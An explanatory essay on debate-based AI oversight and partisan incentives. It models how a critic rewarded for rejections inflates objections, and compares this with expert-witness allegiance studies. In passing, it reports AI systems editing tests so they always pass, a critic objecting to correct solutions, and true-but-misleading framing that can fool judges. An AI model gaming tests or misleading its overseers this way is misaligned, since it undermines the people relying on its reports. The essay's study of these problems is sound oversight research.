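# Partisan incentives and inflated criticism in debate-based AI oversight

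## How AI debate works and what its critic is asked to do

In AI safety research, debate is a way of supervising AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a judge. The judge, either a person or a less capable model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for training systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. In a common version, one system, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it, and another, the critic, examines the answer and reports flaws in it.

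### Why judges want help

Part of the difficulty is volume. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. AI tools let developers produce code changes faster than their colleagues could read them, and developers described fatigue and reviews that were shallow or skipped. Those who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because somebody still has to decide whether the AI reviewer's comments are right.

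Some work is also hard to judge however much time the judge has. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices that could reasonably have gone another way, and some requirements go unstated, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing only the most surprising. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished project directly. Poor supervision can also teach AI systems the wrong behaviour. In slightly misconfigured training on software tasks, they have learned to edit the tests so that the tests always pass.

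Asking the system to explain itself does not solve the problem. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that an explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Models also now give users arguments that those users could not have produced. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI arguments for false claims were as persuasive as arguments for true ones when listeners started with little confidence. People who were already confident in the truth were harder to mislead. But participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

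Irving and colleagues describe tasks that are progressively harder for people to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise a good performance. In harder cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so a second system that points out flaws would help. But its objections may be just as hard to assess and may have flaws of their own. In debate, the systems therefore keep criticising each other's statements until they reach one that a person can judge.

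### The debate game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

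Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, answering the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. Each debater picks the objection that most damages the other's case, so neither has to list every consideration for and against the two places. A debater who abandons their original answer, as Alice would by switching to Hawaii, loses.

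The game is mainly used for training. A model plays against a copy of itself, as Go programs do, and learns to give answers that survive attack. After training, users can simply take the answer from step 2. The hope that such answers will be true depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

A little notation shows how much the judge has to contribute. Let *q* be the question, *x* Alice's answer and *y* Bob's reply, and let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice and 0 otherwise. Alice can secure a win in this two-statement debate when

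∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some answer exists that wins against every possible reply. Longer debates add further alternations of "some" and "every". Irving and colleagues prove that with enough of them a judge capable only of fast computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that takes in every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory and is thought to reach far beyond what such a judge could solve alone. But "every possible reply" includes the false and misleading ones. In the proof, the theorist may choose a judge whom no bad reply can sway when the answer is correct. Human judges do not come with that guarantee.

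Irving and colleagues let only one debater win. They considered rewarding both when both are honest, but rejected this because nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance to reward it, so the two systems could collude on lies that sound consistent. A debater that gains from exposing its rival's flaws has no reason to collude. A simple win-or-lose payoff also has a drawback, which they compared to Go. A player who is behind will start a large fight, because a risky move has little downside when defeat is already likely. A losing debater might likewise look for a subtle argument that could turn out to be important or misleading. A graded score, in which the judge gives one debater any number from −1 to 1 and the other its negative, would discourage gambles that make the average result worse.

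### Assigned sides and chosen stances

Neither debater in the original game has to defend a falsehood, because both may choose the same answer. Irving and colleagues contrast this with legal argument, where the sides are fixed. But a debater that agrees with its rival must still beat it to get any reward. Whether debaters may agree and whether they are rewarded for agreeing are separate design choices, and later researchers have combined them in different ways.

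Much of the experimental work uses two debaters with assigned answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited human debaters, most of them from a university debate team, and gave them questions about short stories that the judge had not read. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters could show the judge short verbatim quotations. At the end the judge gave a probability for each answer, and each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability given to their answer, so the debater with the wrong answer had an incentive to make it look right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. To keep models on opposite sides, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026),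 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, required each debater to maintain one coherent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise end up making the same point in different words.

Other researchers use a proposer and a critic that must oppose it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trains one model in both roles on mathematics problems. The proposer writes a solution, the critic writes a critique, and a weaker judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic is therefore rewarded only for votes against the solution, and it learned to object even when instructed to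 confirm correct solutions.

The critic can also be allowed to agree with the proposer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had the critic read a solution to a programming or logic problem and declare whether it agreed before any speeches began. The critic could not switch during the round, but it chose its own stance, unlike the critic in Kenton and colleagues' game, which is in effect assigned a side. Elasky and colleagues regard their critic as closer to a verifier than to an advocate.

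### Consultancy, the comparison method

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a version of debate without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes. A single adviser argues for one of two answers, and the judge asks questions before deciding. The adviser is randomly assigned the correct answer half the time. The adviser may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge receives as much argument per round as in a debate.

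Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to earn high ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns only to sound truthful. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. Unlike a consultant, however, a model in everyday use is not assigned a wrong answer to defend half the time.

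That difference led Roger (2024) to argue in *Open consultancy* that researchers should instead let the adviser pick its own side and reward it for convincing the judge. An adviser seeking that reward will then argue for the truth wherever the truth is easier to argue for. A researcher from the earlier experiments replied that the even split was meant to make methods comparable. If the adviser were already known to be right nine times in ten, the judge could reach 90% accuracy by deferring to it, and the experiment would reveal little about supervision. Both points are fair, but they apply to different uses of the method. Both versions are useful for studying critics, because comparing them isolates the effect of an assigned side when no opponent is present.

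### A correct program and a critic who gains from rejection

Suppose that a proposer has written a program to merge two sorted lists, and that the program is correct. The critic earns 1 − *r*, as in Kenton and colleagues' game, and the judge cannot run the code. If the critic reports that it found nothing wrong, the judge accepts the program 95% of the time and the critic earns 0.05 on average. Now let the critic allege that the program crashes when one list is empty. The allegation is false, but it worries the judge, who accepts the program only 70% of the time. The critic earns 0.30, six times as much. (The figures are invented, but the direction holds whenever the allegation lowers the judge's rate of acceptance at all.)

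The critic also risks very little. If the judge recognizes that the allegation is misleading and accepts the program every time, the critic's reward falls from 0.05 to zero. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading statements that the other debater exposes, but in this game the judge can punish the critic only by accepting the program, which it was nearly certain to do anyway. The proposer may also have no chance to expose a misleading statement, since the critic speaks last in the basic version of Kenton and colleagues' game.

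If the program really does crash on an empty list, the same reward works as its designers intend. The critic has a strong reason to search for the bug and to explain it well. A critic can go wrong in two ways, and the reward treats them differently:

| | Critic alleges the flaw | Critic does not allege the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **The flaw is there** | Correct report | Miss |
| **The flaw is not there** | False alarm | Correct silence |

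A miss loses the critic the votes it could have won. A false alarm loses it almost nothing unless the judge would otherwise have had serious doubts about the program. Both terms describe what the critic reports, not the judge's verdict, since a judge can dismiss a false alarm or notice a flaw that the critic missed. Usage varies in the literature. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, use "false positive" for a judge's endorsement of a wrong answer, which a critic's miss can cause and a false alarm makes less likely.

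### Why courts offer evidence

Courts have long relied on partisans to inform a judge who knows less than they do. In adversarial procedure, typical of common-law countries such as England and the United States, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a neutral judge or jury decides. In inquisitorial procedure, common in continental Europe, the judge or the judge's investigator gathers the evidence; France's investigating judge is the best-known example. Irving and colleagues considered legal argument a useful analogy for debate because experts explain technical matters to judges and jurors who lack the relevant training. Courts also make the effect of taking sides unusually easy to study. Opposing parties often hire experts to assess the same person or documents, and researchers can recreate this in a laboratory by assigning people to sides at random. The analogy is limited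 because a trained critic may be guided only by its reward, without a human expert's reputation or conscience.

The example of the merged lists shows only that the critic has a motive to exaggerate. It doesn't show whether a critic assigned to attack alleges more flaws, or more serious ones, than it would if it had no side. If it does, judges may reject sound answers as a result, or the proposer's replies and the judge's own checks may correct for the excess.

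## What inflated criticism is and how to measure it

A critic inflates its criticism when it alleges more flaws, or more serious ones, than it would report about the same answer if it had no side. Measuring inflation therefore requires comparing the same critic's reports with and without an assigned side. Counting false alarms can't isolate the effect of the side, because a critic assigned to attack the merge program may allege a crash that never happens, but a critic with no side may allege the same crash after misreading the code.

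Economists use a similar definition. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik studied a sender who knows the facts and loses something by misrepresenting them. The sender still almost always claims more than it would if the receiver already knew the facts, which Kartik calls inflated language. The baseline for critics is a critic without a side, which is less demanding because such a critic can still be wrong.

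In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on 12 language-model configurations. In each of 160 scenarios, a model received three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a subject such as a financial product, and summarised them for a person facing a decision. It wrote one summary under a neutral instruction and another after learning that an institution wanted, say, more people to invest. The facts and their order stayed the same. The goal rarely changed which facts the models included, but it tended to make them put the favourable ones earlier and describe them more flatteringly. These models were promoting something, so the results do not measure how much an attacking critic would exaggerate. Researchers could easily adapt the design to do so by replacing the sales goal with an instruction to get the answer rejected.

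The partisan and neutral conditions must differ only in whether the critic is assigned a side. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models with no assigned side whether programs met their requirements. On one set of correct programs, GPT-4o rejected 26% when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any problem. A researcher who compared a partisan critic's written critiques with a neutral critic's yes-or-no answers could easily mistake the effect of having to write a critique for the effect of being assigned a side.

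### Four forms, and what they resemble

Honest error and low ability can both be mistaken for inflation. An honest error is a false allegation the critic would also have made with no side to argue for. A critic of low ability cannot reliably tell sound answers from flawed ones, so it misses real flaws as well as raising false alarms. Both problems persist when the critic has no side. A single critique is seldom enough to tell which of the three explanations is right.

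One form of inflated criticism is inventing a flaw. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsing a report of a security hole in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The hole did not exist, and only a test of the software itself exposed the mistake. The error is hard to attribute to partisanship, because even the reviewers assigned to refute such reports endorsed this one. One case cannot show whether the agents were also bad at this kind of judgement in general. To find out, researchers would need to give them a mixture of real and false reports.

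Exaggerated severity is harder to recognise, because the flaw is real. Even consistent overrating is weak evidence of a self-interested motive, because models with nothing to gain also overrate flaws. Security researchers grade vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 on a scale called CVSS, and those who report them for a bounty typically earn more for more severe ones. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) gave 240 such reports to eight models that had no reward at stake, and every prompting set-up overrated at least 45% of them. One report showed that changing an account's e-mail address required no password. A model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and graded the flaw 6.1. When the researchers restructured the report to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect, the same model graded it 4.2. Feng and colleagues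 point out that one plausible route to serious harm is enough to justify a high grade, while a low grade requires ruling out all such routes, which reports rarely do. A better test of motive would be to pay the same reporters a flat fee and see whether their grades fell.

A critic can also pile up trivial complaints. Suppose a critique of a program makes twelve points, eleven about variable names and missing comments and one about a crash. The list might come from a thorough reviewer, a reviewer who cannot tell a crash from a cosmetic problem, or a partisan who hopes its length will sway the judge. That hope is reasonable, since in early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critics without a word limit soon dominated the game by being verbose. Asking each reviewer to rank the twelve points by severity would expose the one who cannot tell them apart. The thorough reviewer and the partisan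 would both rank the crash first, but the partisan would submit a shorter list if nothing depended on the verdict.

In the remaining form, everything the critic alleges is true but the overall impression is false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the word "paltering" for literally true statements intended to mislead. For example, if a treatment helped patients at eleven of the twelve hospitals in a trial, a critic might write only about the twelfth. An honest reviewer might also focus on that hospital, because an odd result deserves an explanation or because the reviewer doesn't realise that one disappointing hospital in twelve could easily be chance. The criticism is inflated if the same critic, with no side to argue, would have mentioned the other eleven, because the reader comes away believing in a more serious flaw than the critic would otherwise have reported. Neither checking the critic's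 claims one by one nor checking the verdict will detect this. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, observe that debaters whose arguments lead to the correct verdict can still choose which correct claims to present, in what order and with what framing.

### Precision and recall

The quality of a critique is hard to judge even when the critic isn't partisan. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code, and they illustrated the problem with two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the other makes two minor quibbles and no false claims. It isn't obvious which is better, so they had raters score several qualities separately, including whether a critique covered all the severe problems, whether it caught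 a particular known bug, and whether it contained imaginary bugs or nitpicks.

These scores correspond roughly to two standard measures. Precision is the share of alleged flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic alleges. Raising one tends to lower the other. McAleese and colleagues could lengthen CriticGPT's critiques without retraining it by generating many candidates and giving a bonus for each extra passage criticised. The longer critiques were more comprehensive but also contained more spurious claims. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training other models.

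Measuring recall requires a list of the real flaws, so McAleese and colleagues paid people to plant bugs. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, uses a pool of flaws instead. One system, Reviewer2, found 64% of the critical flaws in the pool, compared with 31% for human reviews. About 4% of the flaws Reviewer2 alleged were imaginary, compared with 16% for another system, CycleReviewer. Both error figures are lower bounds, because the model that checked the allegations tended not to reject them, particularly generic ones. A critic could exploit this by keeping its complaints vague.

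### A model of the critic's threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates a critic's ability from its readiness to object. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Applied to a critic, it assumes that the critic examines each answer and forms an impression of how strong the evidence of a flaw is. These impressions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for sound answers and *d*′ for flawed ones. The two distributions overlap because some sound answers look suspicious and some flawed ones look clean. A larger *d*′ means less overlap, and so a more able critic.

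The critic objects when its impression exceeds a reporting threshold, *k*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, then the critic objects to a share *H* of flawed answers and a share *F* of sound ones, where

*H* = Φ(*d*′ − *k*) and *F* = Φ(−*k*).

Taking a side may lower *k* without changing *d*′. The critic sees exactly what it saw before, but objects on weaker evidence.

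Suppose that *d*′ is 1.5 and that 20% of answers are flawed. An unaligned critic sets its threshold at 0.75, halfway between the two means, and a partisan with the same ability sets it at 0. For every 1,000 answers, of which 200 are flawed:

| | *k* = 0.75 | *k* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers that draw an objection | 155 of 200 (77%) | 187 of 200 (93%) |
| Sound answers that draw an objection | 181 of 800 (23%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
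| Chance of a flaw after an objection | 46% | 32% |
| Chance of a flaw after silence | 7% | 3% |

The top row shows the critic's recall and the third row shows its precision, counting one objection per answer. Lowering the threshold catches 32 more flawed answers but also raises 219 more false alarms, so an objection is weaker evidence of a flaw. An answer that draws no objection is probably sound, and more likely to be so than at the higher threshold, because the critic now objects at the slightest suspicion.

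Which critic is more useful depends on the judge's threshold for accepting or rejecting an answer. A judge who may accept an answer only if the chance of a flaw is below 5% can accept none with the unaligned critic's help, but can accept the 413 answers on which the partisan critic stays silent. A judge who rejects an answer only if the chance of a flaw exceeds 40% is better served by the unaligned critic, because its objections justify rejection and the partisan's do not.

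Precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 1% of answers were flawed, the unaligned critic's precision would fall from 46% to 3%, even with the same ability and threshold. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The reports wasted the maintainers' time, but the low share isn't enough to establish whether the senders exaggerated.

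Overall accuracy is just as ambiguous. The partisan judges about 59% of answers correctly, but so would a critic with no bias towards objecting and almost no ability (a *d*′ of 0.44). In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found two models that were almost equally accurate at deciding when to use a software tool, although one rarely used it and the other used it most of the time. Researchers can separate ability from threshold if they know which answers are flawed. They convert *H* and *F* back into positions on the normal curve and subtract the second from the first to get *d*′, which for the partisan is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. A critic with a low *d*′ needs to be replaced with a more capable one, while a critic with a low *k* needs only a different standard of evidence.

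### Whether a threshold can move alone

There is good evidence that instructions and circumstances can shift a threshold while leaving ability largely unchanged. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell the guilty from the innocent. Language models behave similarly. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models on harmful and harmless requests. All 13 refused more readily when their instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering, while the effects on their ability to tell the requests apart were smaller and less consistent. Dong and colleagues shifted thresholds by directly altering the models' internal activity, again with no significant change in ability.

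The closest case to a critic is in *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), where five models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how carefully another AI had supposedly verified them. When the evidence did not identify the restaurant it described, adding this account raised the models' false alarm rate from 39% to 60% and lowered their accuracy from 80% to 70%, while *d*′ stayed at roughly 2.3 to 2.7. Three of the five models accounted for most of the change.

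None of these experiments assigned anyone a side, so they show only that the mechanism is possible. Studies of expert witnesses test it more directly. Assigning a critic a side could also raise *d*′, if the reward for finding flaws makes the critic search harder.

The normal curves are also a simplification. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that the evidence distributions of three language models had unequal spreads, and that raising the randomness of their output changed both ability and threshold. When the spreads are unequal, *d*′ calculated from yes-or-no answers can appear to change even though only the threshold has moved. Researchers can check for this by asking critics how confident they are in each objection. A single threshold for objecting also cannot represent exaggerated severity or selective emphasis. The figures of 46% and 32% only illustrate how a side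 could affect a judge and are not estimates for any real critic.

### When the critic must object

The model has a limiting case that matters for debate. When a judge hears an objection, the odds of a flaw are multiplied by *H*/*F*:

odds after the objection = odds before × *H*/*F*.

With 20% of answers flawed, the odds that an answer is flawed start at 1 to 4. An objection multiplies them by 3.4 if the critic's threshold is 0.75 and by 1.9 if it is 0. As the threshold falls further, *H* and *F* both approach 1, and so does their ratio. A critic with an assigned side, who must object to every answer, is at this limit, so its objection multiplies the odds by exactly 1 and the chance of a flaw stays at 20%. Even if the critic recognises every flaw, the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects, and never has its silence as evidence that an answer is sound.

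The content of the objection can still help if the judge can check it. If the critic alleges that the merge program crashes on an empty list, for example, the judge may be able to run it on one. Suppose that such checks uphold the critic's objection for 80% of flawed answers and 10% of sound ones. An upheld objection then multiplies the odds of a flaw by 8 and raises the probability to 67%, while a rejected one lowers it to 5%. The critic's ability matters again, because an able critic directs the judge to the right place. But if its arguments are so technical that the judge upholds 80% of them whether or not the answer is flawed, an upheld objection again leaves the odds unchanged.

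A compulsory critic also produces misleading experimental results. It objects to every flawed answer, so it appears to have perfect recall even if it never identifies an actual flaw. Chen and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by counting "right-reason hits", in which the checker named the requirement that the recommendation violated. In their experiment, 98% of correct rejections were right-reason hits.

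If the critic is allowed to agree, its stance becomes informative again, provided that it objects to flawed answers more often than to sound ones. Elasky and colleagues instructed their critic to agree with any reasonable solution, and warned that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge found correct. Such a penalty gives the critic a reason to raise its threshold for objecting.

### A judge who does not know the threshold

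So far the judge has known how readily the critic objects. Now suppose the judge believes the critic's threshold for objecting is 0.75, but taking a side has lowered it to 0. After an objection, the judge puts the chance of a flaw at 46%, but the true figure is 32%. After silence, the judge puts it at 7%, but the true figure is 3%. Averaged over all 1,000 answers, the judge believes about 30% are flawed, when 20% are.

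Suppose this judge rejects an answer whenever the chance of a flaw seems to exceed 40%. With the partisan critic, it rejects 587 answers, 400 of them sound, compared with 336 answers, 181 of them sound, with the unaligned critic. A judge who knew about the partisan's lower threshold would estimate the chance of a flaw correctly, but could not recover the information lost because of that threshold. No objection would raise its estimate above 40%, so it would reject no sound answers but would accept all 200 flawed ones.

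A judge who knows how much a critic exaggerates can sometimes recover the truth. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models senders, such as financial analysts, who gain when investors think highly of a stock. The analysts inflate their reports. Credulous investors believe them, while sophisticated investors know how much inflation to expect and correct for it. They can do this because the model's scale has no upper limit, so every true value can have its own inflated report. If everyone who reports a vulnerability adds two points to its grade, the reader can subtract two. On a scale that stops at 10, however, flaws that deserve an 8, a 9 or a 10 all receive a 10. Kartik found this bunching at the top however strongly senders were deterred from lying. A critic that can only object or stay silent has a scale with two values, so even a sophisticated judge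 can recover little from its reports.

An AI judge may also misuse what it knows about the critic. In *Represented but misread* (2026), researchers told models what share of a set of texts was AI-written before asking them to classify each one. After their initial training, models gave this figure too little weight, and in five of six model families, further training as assistants made them give it too much. A judge told that its critic objects to half of all sound answers might therefore discount the objections too little, or dismiss valid ones.

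## How working for one side changes an expert's judgement

About twenty American states can hold sex offenders in secure hospitals after their prison sentences end, if a court decides that they are still dangerous. The prosecution and the defence often each hire a psychologist to assess the offender, and both psychologists may use the same scoring instrument, so their scores are easy to compare. A team led by the psychologist Daniel Murrie did this in 2008 for 23 trials in Texas, as Short (2024) recounts in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*. The prosecution's experts rated offenders as more psychopathic than the defence's experts did, with an effect size (*d*) of 1.03. In other words, the two sides' averages were about one standard deviation apart. (This *d* compares two groups of experts and is not the *d*′ that measured a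 critic's ability.)

A gap that large could equally be an allegiance effect or a selection effect. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) describes several ways selection could produce it. Lawyers can hire experts whose attitudes already favour their side, or call only those whose findings turn out to help. Experts may also refuse to work for a side they dislike. Trial records cannot distinguish the two effects, because they never contain the score the same expert would have given if the other side had hired them.

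### An experiment on hired experts

To rule out selection, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues assigned the experts to sides themselves in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training in two scoring instruments. In exchange, the experts agreed to come back and score case files for about $400. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people took the training and 108 returned three weeks later. Each met for 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence.

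The lawyer's script was only mildly partisan. When acting for the defence, for example, he said that not every sex offender is at high risk of reoffending. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that he also hinted at more paid work. Experts on both sides received the same files on four offenders, which contained genuine court and prison records, earlier psychological evaluations and an interview transcript that the researchers had made up. Four participants guessed that the consultation was a sham. The final analysis covered 99 experts, 50 on the prosecution side and 49 on the defence side.

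The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for judgement than the Static-99R. The PCL-R gives a score out of 40, and the scorer has to decide such things as whether the offender is superficially charming. The Static-99R, which estimates the risk of another sexual offence, has a maximum score of 12 and relies mostly on facts in the record, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions.

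On three of the four cases, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts. The remaining offender was so low in psychopathy that the scores had less room to diverge. The effects on the Static-99R were smaller:

| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size (*d*) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that a prosecution expert outscores a defence expert | 65% to 73% | 54% to 62% |
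| Pairs in which the prosecution expert's score is higher by more than two standard errors | 29% | 18% to 20% |

If the scores are normally distributed, the chances of one expert outscoring another can be calculated from the effect sizes. They would be 50% if the side that hired the expert made no difference. The PCL-R effects are only the statistically significant ones. According to Short, none of the Static-99R effects were significant, but the forensic psychologist Karen Franklin says that one of the four was, in an account that RSOL Wisconsin reposted as *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them*.

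Two standard errors on the PCL-R is about six points, a difference that matters in practice because a score of 30 or more is usually taken to indicate danger. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should put the prosecution's expert more than six points higher in fewer than 3% of pairs. The observed share, 29%, is far larger, but the difference overstates the effect of allegiance because experts on the same side also disagreed widely. In one case, according to Franklin, the prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and the defence experts' from about 17 to 34.

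A rough calculation separates the effect of allegiance from that of differences between individual experts. A three-point gap with an effect size of 0.7, the middle of the reported range, implies a standard deviation of about 4.3 points within each side. With that much spread, the prosecution's expert would score more than six points higher in about 16% of pairs even without allegiance. Allegiance therefore seems to have nearly doubled the frequency of large gaps, rather than multiplying it by ten. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, also treat differences between individual evaluators as a separate source of unreliability.

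The researchers could not identify which experts were susceptible. Experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not predict susceptibility, so a court cannot easily avoid the problem by hiring more experienced people. The effect did not come from a handful of extreme scorers, but Murrie stressed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert's scoring was biased.

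Murrie and colleagues expected allegiance to be stronger in real cases, where experts may deal with the same lawyer for months and can gather different information by asking the offender different questions. That is plausible, but real experts also know that opposing lawyers may question them about every score, which the participants had less reason to worry about.

The weaker allegiance effect on the Static-99R suggests that strict scoring rules probably limit how far a partisan can shift a score, but a partisan can still choose how to present it. Reoffending rates depend on how long researchers follow offenders and which offenders they include, so the same score can sound reassuring or alarming depending on which rate an evaluator reports. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, found that defence evaluators were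 more likely to favour five-year rates from routine samples of offenders, while prosecution evaluators were more likely to favour ten-year rates from high-risk samples. The evaluators were not randomly assigned to sides, so selection may explain some of the difference. An AI critic with a strict scale for grading bugs could similarly give a bug the correct grade and then describe the worst accident that a bug of that grade ever caused.

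### What selection adds

Murrie and colleagues' experiment shows that taking a side can change an expert's judgement. The selection of experts may still matter in real trials, where both effects can operate at once.

Neal studied one kind of selection, in which experts choose whom to work for. She asked forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty how strongly they supported it, on a scale from 1 to 9. She also asked whether they would evaluate a defendant in a capital case for the prosecution, the defence or the court. Of the 206 who answered fully, 68% would work for any of the three and 20% for none. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Those who refused only the prosecution were the most opposed to the death penalty, averaging 2.0 on the scale, compared with 3.3 for those who would work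 for any of the three.

By itself this would tilt the evidence only slightly. If lawyers hired at random from the experts willing to work for them, the prosecution's experts would average 3.33 on Neal's scale and the defence's 3.18. But lawyers don't hire at random, and a defence lawyer who knows the field could choose to hire only from the 9%. Neal suggests that the effects may also compound, since an expert who already favours one side may move further towards it after hearing that side's theory of the case. Her survey measured which cases experts said they would accept, not the cases they took or the opinions they gave, so it doesn't show how much selection contributes to the gaps seen in court.

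Comparing the studies does not answer that question either. The effect size was 1.03 in the Texas trials and at most 0.85 in the experiment, but the difference could just as easily come from longer contact with lawyers or different evidence as from selection.

AI debate can have a selection effect even if one model plays every role. Suppose a system drafts fifty critiques of the merge program and submits the one most likely to get the program rejected. That critique may be badly inflated even if the model wrote every draft under neutral instructions. Removing the assigned side from the model's instructions would then not fix the problem.

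### Which evidence is open to allegiance

Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes an experiment in which McAuliff and Arter (2016) varied the quality of the evidence as well as the side seeking the experts' help. They asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated abuse case. Some experts reviewed a version in which the officer's questioning was highly suggestive, and therefore likely to distort the girl's account, while the rest reviewed a much less suggestive one. McAuliff and Arter told half the experts that the prosecution wanted their help, and the others that the defence did.

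The side the experts worked for affected what they planned to talk about in court, but only when they had read the better interview. With that interview, prosecution experts focused more on points that supported the girl's account, and defence experts focused more on points that undermined it. When the interview was bad, experts on both sides concentrated on its faults.

The defence experts in this study are the closest human equivalent to a critic with an assigned side, because their side gained from attacking the evidence. The prosecution's experts changed the emphasis of their planned testimony according to which interview they had read. The defence's experts did not, so a juror could learn little from their emphasis about whether the interview was sound. Yet they still seem to have been able to tell the interviews apart. When McAuliff and Arter asked experts on both sides to rate the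 interview's quality and the girl's accuracy, they rated the suggestive version lower, and the side they worked for made no significant difference.

Criticising an interview may also be easier than supporting it. McAuliff and Arter point out that a single fault can spoil an interview, and that some experts will call one good only if it is nearly flawless. Experts on both sides paid more attention to faults overall. A defence expert who wants to criticise can therefore usually do so without inventing a flaw.

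McAuliff and Arter conclude that allegiance is probably more common than previously thought, because most real interviews are neither excellent nor terrible. That goes somewhat beyond their data. They tested only two interviews and found the effect with the better one, but they did not test any interviews of middling quality.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the effect appears at all. Sauerland, Otgaar and colleagues (2020), in *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, had students act as expert witnesses in an abuse case, each with a letter of appointment from the defence or the prosecution. In all three experiments, with between 123 and 143 participants each, students appointed by the defence considered the allegations less reliable than those appointed by the prosecution did. Arbiyah, Otgaar and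 colleagues (2023), in *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements*, used the same case file and similar letters with 205 students, but found that the side made no difference. The groups' average assessments were so close that a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

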